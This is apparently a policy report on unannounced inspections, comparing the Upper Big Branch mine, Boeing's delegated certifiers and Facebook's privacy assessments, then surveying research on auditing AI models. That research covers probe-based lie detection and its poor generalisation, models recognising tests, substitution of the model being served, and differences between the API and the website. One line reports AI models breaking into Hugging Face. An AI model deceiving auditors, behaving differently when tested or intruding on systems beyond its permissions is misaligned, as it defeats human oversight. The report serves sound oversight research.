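On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A senator explained at a later U.S. Senate hearing that small methane ignitions are relatively harmless in a well-kept mine, but that this one set off coal dust that had built up in violation of safety laws. Inspectors from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) were supposed to find such hazards, and the law already prohibited warning the mine of their visits.

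The inspections were unannounced, but the mine's owner, Massey Energy, had staff warn workers underground as soon as inspectors arrived, according to MSHA's accident investigation. In a review of its own work, MSHA (2012) found that these warnings allowed foremen to correct violations before the inspectors saw them. A miner told senators that Massey's mines followed the safety laws only when inspectors were present.

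Massey's managers also kept information from inspectors by telling miners that raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk. In the roughly four years before the explosion, MSHA received no safety complaint from anyone working in the mine. Three independent reports supported MSHA's conclusions, according to the Department of Labor. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, admitted conspiring to give advance notice of inspections.

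MSHA then enforced the ban on warnings much more strictly. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, reported that guards could no longer tell even a mine's own safety department that inspectors had arrived. Inspectors often took control of the mine's phones and radios before going underground. A mine that gave a warning risked an injunction, a fine of up to $220,000 or criminal charges.

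Warnings continued in 2012, when MSHA caught another mine giving notice of an inspection. The agency's head said that "current penalties are not sufficient to deter this type of conduct" (Department of Labor). Having inspectors take over the phones is a better remedy because it works even if a company doesn't fear the fine. At an AI developer, one chat message would warn everybody, and inspectors can't confiscate every laptop, which is another reason to secure copies of the records before they arrive.

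### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, these delegates act for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. They are supposed to catch unsafe designs and badly built aircraft, even if that delays a delivery.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, partly because of a flaw in the flight-control system. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process (Insurance Journal, 2021), which suggests that the process itself was inadequate. The audit also concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the delegates were "adequately independent", according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions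 lack of FAA oversight*.

There is direct evidence that managers pressured delegates. In 2020 the FAA proposed fines of $1.25 million, alleging that at least four managers had pressed or interfered with delegates at Boeing's South Carolina factory (Insurance Journal, *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure*, 2020). A year later, in a letter quoted by Stars and Stripes (2021), an FAA manager wrote that Boeing's structure offered "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence". This doesn't prove that pressure caused the crashes, and the South Carolina factory builds a different aircraft, the 787.

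After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over who could serve as a delegate and made it easier to punish interference. Boeing also reorganised the delegates' management. An expert panel that reported to the FAA in 2024 found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference, according to The Air Current. But managers could still retaliate through pay and performance rankings, and safety staff feared repercussions for raising concerns, as AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight* reported.

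In January 2024 a badly installed panel blew off a new 737 MAX in flight, but the aircraft landed safely. That October the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories ineffective and made 16 recommendations. The FAA had not shown how it would resolve complaints of pressure on delegates, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024).

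Pressure on delegates seems to have continued after the reforms. In September 2025 the FAA proposed further fines of $3.1 million for violations in late 2023 and early 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, although the delegate thought the plane did not meet the standards.

Later that month the FAA nonetheless let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a right it had earlier taken away. Boeing would issue them in alternate weeks, and FAA inspectors would issue them in the others. If the FAA published how many faults each group found, and how many it missed that airlines discovered after delivery, outsiders could see whether Boeing's delegates were more lenient than officials.

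The internal safety teams that AI companies have promised under the White House accord will be in much the same position as these delegates. They may know the models better than any outsider, but their managers will decide their pay and promotion.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 Facebook settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers. The FTC's order required an outside professional to assess Facebook's privacy programme every two years. Facebook selected and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, and an FTC official had to approve the choice.

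The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to share it. It collected the data between 2014 and 2016, according to the campaign group EPIC, and Facebook knew about it in 2015. PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 (NDTV, 2018) nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". EPIC (2018) obtained the report through a freedom of information request.

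PwC's wording shows how this could happen. It based its opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. Facebook described its controls, and PwC assessed whether they worked as described. If the description included no effective way to find out what app developers did with users' data, every listed control could pass while the data leaked. PwC may have been correct, but it answered a narrower question than the one the public cared about. A compliance review of an AI developer has the same limit.

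In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter FTC order. The assessor must now gather and test evidence independently and may not rely primarily on what managers assert. The assessor reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors, and the FTC can remove the assessor.

There is some evidence that this worked. In 2023 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the new order, citing gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had found in the privacy programme. Meta, Facebook's parent company, disputed the case. But the assessor had reported serious problems despite being paid by the company, which suggests that broader testing and protection from dismissal can make up for some of the drawbacks of the client-pays model.

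### Sorting the failures by cause

Most of the cases had several causes, and it isn't always clear how much each contributed.

| Cause | Where it mattered most | Where it may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Advance warning | KPMG; Upper Big Branch | PIP, which knew the date of every visit |
| Payment or employment by the inspected company | Boeing | PIP; Facebook |
| Narrow scope | Facebook; PIP | KPMG, because inspectors saw only the auditor's files |
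| Weak powers | Upper Big Branch, where the penalties did not deter warnings | KPMG, because fraud law did not cover the leak |
| Lack of skill | No clear case | PIP, if auditors overlooked the mismatch; Boeing, because the FAA was short of engineers |

The rules provided for surprise at KPMG and Upper Big Branch, but insiders gave warning of the inspections. A regulator that wants to surprise AI developers should therefore worry more about how many people know the date than about whether the law allows an unannounced visit. Surprise would have made little difference at Facebook, where PwC was examining the wrong thing, or at Boeing, where the checkers worked in the factory every day.

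PIP is the hardest case to classify. Unannounced visits might have found industrial silicone on the premises, but an auditor on an announced visit might also have detected it by adding up the company's gel orders. TÜV may also have been reluctant to distrust a paying customer, though the French rulings against TÜV were based on negligence.

Investigators can prove that someone warned of an audit much more easily than they can prove that payment influenced the auditor. A warning leaves phone records and emails, and the people who gave it can confess. An auditor who wants to keep a client may choose not to ask an awkward question, and no document will record why. Scandals therefore probably make advance warning look more important, compared with payment, than it is. The Gujarat trial and the history of bond ratings are better evidence of the effect of payment, because they did not depend on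 proving anyone's motive.

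## Technical studies of what an auditor of an AI model can verify

Unlike a factory inspector, who visits the one place where the work happens, an auditor of an AI model usually examines a copy. The developer can run this copy on separate computers from those that serve customers and employees. Even if the auditor requests access without warning, she learns little about what customers get unless she can also check that her copy matches theirs.

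Software is easier to inspect than a factory in one way. A developer that keeps old versions of a model can let an auditor test in April the exact version that employees used in March, but no one can inspect a factory floor as it was a month earlier.

### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for letting auditors see more than a model's answers. An auditor with only black-box access can prove that a model sometimes gives harmful answers by finding one, but she can't prove that it never does, because she can try only a tiny share of the possible questions. She also can't test the model separately from the filters around it.

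The paper gives the example of a model that may flatter users by adapting to their politics. A black-box auditor would compare the model's answers to many liberal and conservative users. An auditor with white-box access could train a program to detect a user's politics in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a conversation. If the program fails, that is stronger evidence than the black-box comparison that the model treats both groups alike, though the program may have been too weak to detect the difference.

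White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether harmful abilities resurface. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documents and the results of internal tests. The table combines their categories with the staff interviews that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

| Access to | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
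|---|---|---|
| The public interface | What the product answers, and roughly how often it gives harmful answers | Whether the model or a filter produced a refusal; anything about unreleased models |
| An internal interface | What the model can do with its filters off; sometimes its reasoning and the probability of each word | Rare failures; whether customers will get the same version |
| The weights | Whether hidden abilities resurface after fine-tuning; some of what the model represents internally | How the company built, tested and used the model |
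| Training records and internal tests | What went into the model, and what staff tested and found | Whether the records are complete |
| Staff | How people made decisions and what they did in practice | Whether they remember accurately and speak freely |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit and note that it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since a minimum need not be enough for every purpose. To reduce the risk of theft, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices.

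In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separately rate three forms of access, which are access to the model itself, information about it and time to study it. They suggest that black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access with substantial information for a model with a significant jump in abilities. White-box access with comprehensive information might suit a step-change in abilities, or a case where the release decision depends on the results.

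The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones in three weeks or less. However, a longer evaluation has to start earlier, and the developer may change the model substantially before releasing it.

### How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

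Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques but did not measure how much each kind of access adds to a particular audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, dated 25 November.

They simulated an auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that they trained to do the auditor's job. They then varied three resources:

- **Access.** The probe saw only the model's answer, then also a number or numbers showing how likely the model thought its answer was, then one or more of the model's internal layers.
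- **Data.** The probe had more or fewer of the model's responses to work with.
- **Compute.** The probe itself was larger or smaller.

Goyal and colleagues tested combinations of resources on three tasks, which let them see when more of one resource made up for less of another.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and compute |
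| Tell whether a reported answer really belongs to the question asked | 1,500 small classifiers | Access |
| Tell whether a chatbot's reply is a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer |

The fairness gap between two groups is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone. More queries or a larger probe reduced the average error by up to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by no more than 0.03.

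For the other tasks, the score is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only yes-or-no answers could not determine whether they belonged to the questions, however many answers it had. Access to everything, including the layer nearest the input, raised the average score to about 0.69.

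In lie detection, access to the layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data largely made up for the lack of internal access. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, it scored 0.98. A developer that didn't want to reveal a whole model might therefore offer an auditor one layer and many example conversations.

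But 0.98 is far too optimistic for a real audit, because the auditor won't know in advance which kind of lie to look for. Goyal and colleagues trained the probe on models instructed to lie, then tested it on other kinds of lies, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data usually made these results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned to recognise the effects of the instruction instead of lying in general.

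The experiment makes other assumptions that matter:

- The small classifiers take only five inputs and learned from artificial data, so the first two results may not hold for a frontier model.
- The researchers knew the right answers when they trained the probes. An auditor would have to get reliable examples of honest and dishonest behaviour from somewhere.
- The paper's charts of the trade-offs show the best of 64 runs for each combination, and an auditor can't count on being that lucky. On the other hand, a better probe might achieve more with the same resources.

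The paper also didn't vary access to weights, training data, documents or staff, so its finding of diminishing returns applies only to internal layers. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to an external interface failed. Because the successful team had both, this comparison can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

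### Testing the public product through ordinary accounts

The nearest equivalent of a spot check is to test a public chatbot through ordinary accounts. The auditor sends the same questions to the public chatbot and to the version the developer gave evaluators, then compares the answers. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists the use of "sock-puppet" accounts, which imitate ordinary users, among five established ways of auditing online platforms. It cautions that tests of outputs show effects but reveal little about their causes.

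The test can be run without the developer's knowledge, whereas the developer would know about an EU evaluation even with its logs switched off. Models can sometimes recognise a test, as Goyal and colleagues note, so a model may recognise this one even if the developer is unaware of it.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that if an auditor uses only an interface that the company provides for audits, good answers from it can't establish that the public gets the same answers. She needs a source that the company can't adjust for her, such as the public product.

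An auditor can compare two sources that don't match perfectly, as long as she knows how often they would disagree by accident. In a simulation with census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues matched records by guessing people's gender from their names, and the guesses were right 94.2% of the time. An honest company would therefore produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, and only a count well above that would be suspicious. With 127 comparisons out of 750 total queries, the auditor detected a discrepancy 70% of the time. The auditor must get the expected error rate from an independent source, because a company that supplied it could explain away any mismatch. The simulation used yes-or-no decisions, which are much easier to compare than a chatbot's free-form answers.

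In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared two public routes to the same models, the ordinary chat website and the API. The API is the interface through which programmers send questions to a model, and researchers often use it for tests. The team tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine sets of questions, using 11 new accounts. They started a fresh browser session for each trial, turned off personalisation and sent each question by both routes within seconds.

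All seven systems scored higher through the API than through the website, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The API's answers were also more consistent across attempts. For one version of ChatGPT, the gap between the API and the website was about as large as the average difference between two successive versions of the model. Giving the API what were believed to be the website's hidden instructions barely changed the accuracy gap.

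Other studies also found differences between API and website behaviour, in both directions. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues' *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that the older ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web.

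If the public product and the evaluators' version give different answers, that is not enough to show that the developer supplied a different model, because filters, hidden instructions and other software around the model can also change its answers. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes led to the same underlying version. Given these results, Cen and Alur's claim that black-box audits faithfully reflect how a system behaves in practice holds only if the auditor tests the product that people use.

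Covert tests may also break a company's terms of service, which often restrict automated use of its website. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to protect auditors who test in good faith. Such protection would be especially useful for covert tests, because asking permission for each one would alert the company.

### A worked example: telling 1% from 3%

Suppose the version that a developer gave evaluators produces harmful answers to 1% of risky questions, and an auditor suspects that the rate for the public version is 3%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally safe. The number of questions she needs for each version is roughly:

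**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97] ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)²**

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives about 765, and a slightly more exact one gives about 770. She would expect around 8 harmful answers from the evaluators' version and 23 from the public one.

At the pace Wang and colleagues set themselves, 150 questions every three hours, 770 questions would take a little over 15 hours. Smaller differences need far more:

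| Rates to tell apart | Questions per version |
|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | About 770 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | About 7,800 |

The questions should all be different, because asking 77 questions ten times each reveals much less about how the model handles new questions than asking 770 different ones. Grading mistakes also increase the number of questions needed. If the auditor's grading software wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, she needs about 1,160 questions per version to tell a 1% rate of harmful answers from a 3% rate.

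If the auditor finds the difference, she still has to explain it. She could ask the developer for the hidden instructions, filter settings and exact version used for each set of answers, then repeat the test with these matched. But if customers get harmful answers 3% of the time, the product is less safe than the evaluators' results suggested, whatever the cause.

### Checking which model a provider serves

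In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to check whether a company that sells access to a named model really runs that model. They focused especially on quantised models, compressed copies that store the weights less precisely and cost less to run.

A model's text alone was poor evidence of which model was running. Programs trained to tell a quantised (compressed) model's writing from the original's were right about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Asking a model what it was sometimes revealed its family, but not reliably its size or whether it was quantised. Quantised models scored almost the same as the originals on standard tests. For example, one large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantised copy scored 77.8%.

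The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are much more revealing, but many providers don't disclose them. The auditor also needs her own copy of the genuine model for comparison, and she can't get one for a private model unless the developer cooperates.

Cai and colleagues considered secure hardware the most robust solution. A protected area of a chip can issue a signed record of the software and weights it is running. In their test with a small model, using this hardware reduced total output by less than 3% when the system handled 64 requests at once. An auditor who had recorded a digital fingerprint of the weights she tested could later confirm that customers were getting the same ones. But the provider has to install the system, and the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

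Newer tests extract more information from a model's text output. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to make simple choices, such as picking a letter, number or colour. Models have different favourites, so the pattern of choices can identify the model. An audit takes 250 requests, 50 for each of five questions. For the four models in their cost analysis, an audit gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents.

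That is a big improvement, but Miao and colleagues compared 16 distinct models. They did not compare a model with a compressed copy of itself, a substitution that the text tests had failed to detect in 2025. Changing a model's settings can also trigger an alarm. The test requires a trusted source for the genuine model, usually the developer's own service, so it is better suited to checking resellers than developers.

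There is evidence that resellers need checking. *KBF* (2026) tested 11 outside platforms and flagged 12 of the services on them as statistically inconsistent with the advertised model, though this does not prove fraud. Ten of the 12 were supposed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive private models in the survey.

Even an honest provider may change a model during an audit. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) found that the model offered under a given name could change while researchers were testing it, and that providers' documentation contradicted their systems' behaviour four times. It recommends recording the version name returned with every answer. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that audit findings lapse automatically once a key assumption behind them no longer holds.

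### What remote testing cannot reach

An outsider can't use an ordinary account to test a model that only employees can use. In the earlier example, engineers started using a new model on 2 March, four weeks before the safety team finished its tests. An auditor who tested the company's public chatbot that month would have found nothing wrong, because the chatbot ran on a different model. A complete copy of the new model's weights would not have revealed the breach either, since weights don't record who used a model or when.

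Abandoned tests are also hard to find from outside. If staff stop a test because they dislike the early results, an auditor with the model's weights can run the same test, but she won't learn that the company already knew the answer. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Records of computing jobs could help by showing, for example, a test that ran for two days and produced no report, which the company should then explain.

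An auditor needs minutes, messages and interviews, preferably with several people who were at the meeting where managers decided to release a model, to learn why they released it and whether anyone objected. Testing the model can't show either. An embedded evaluator might be able to attend the meeting.

Working at the company's offices doesn't guarantee this kind of access, though. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The researchers investigated only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They also could not query the main model involved, which even a black-box test would have allowed.
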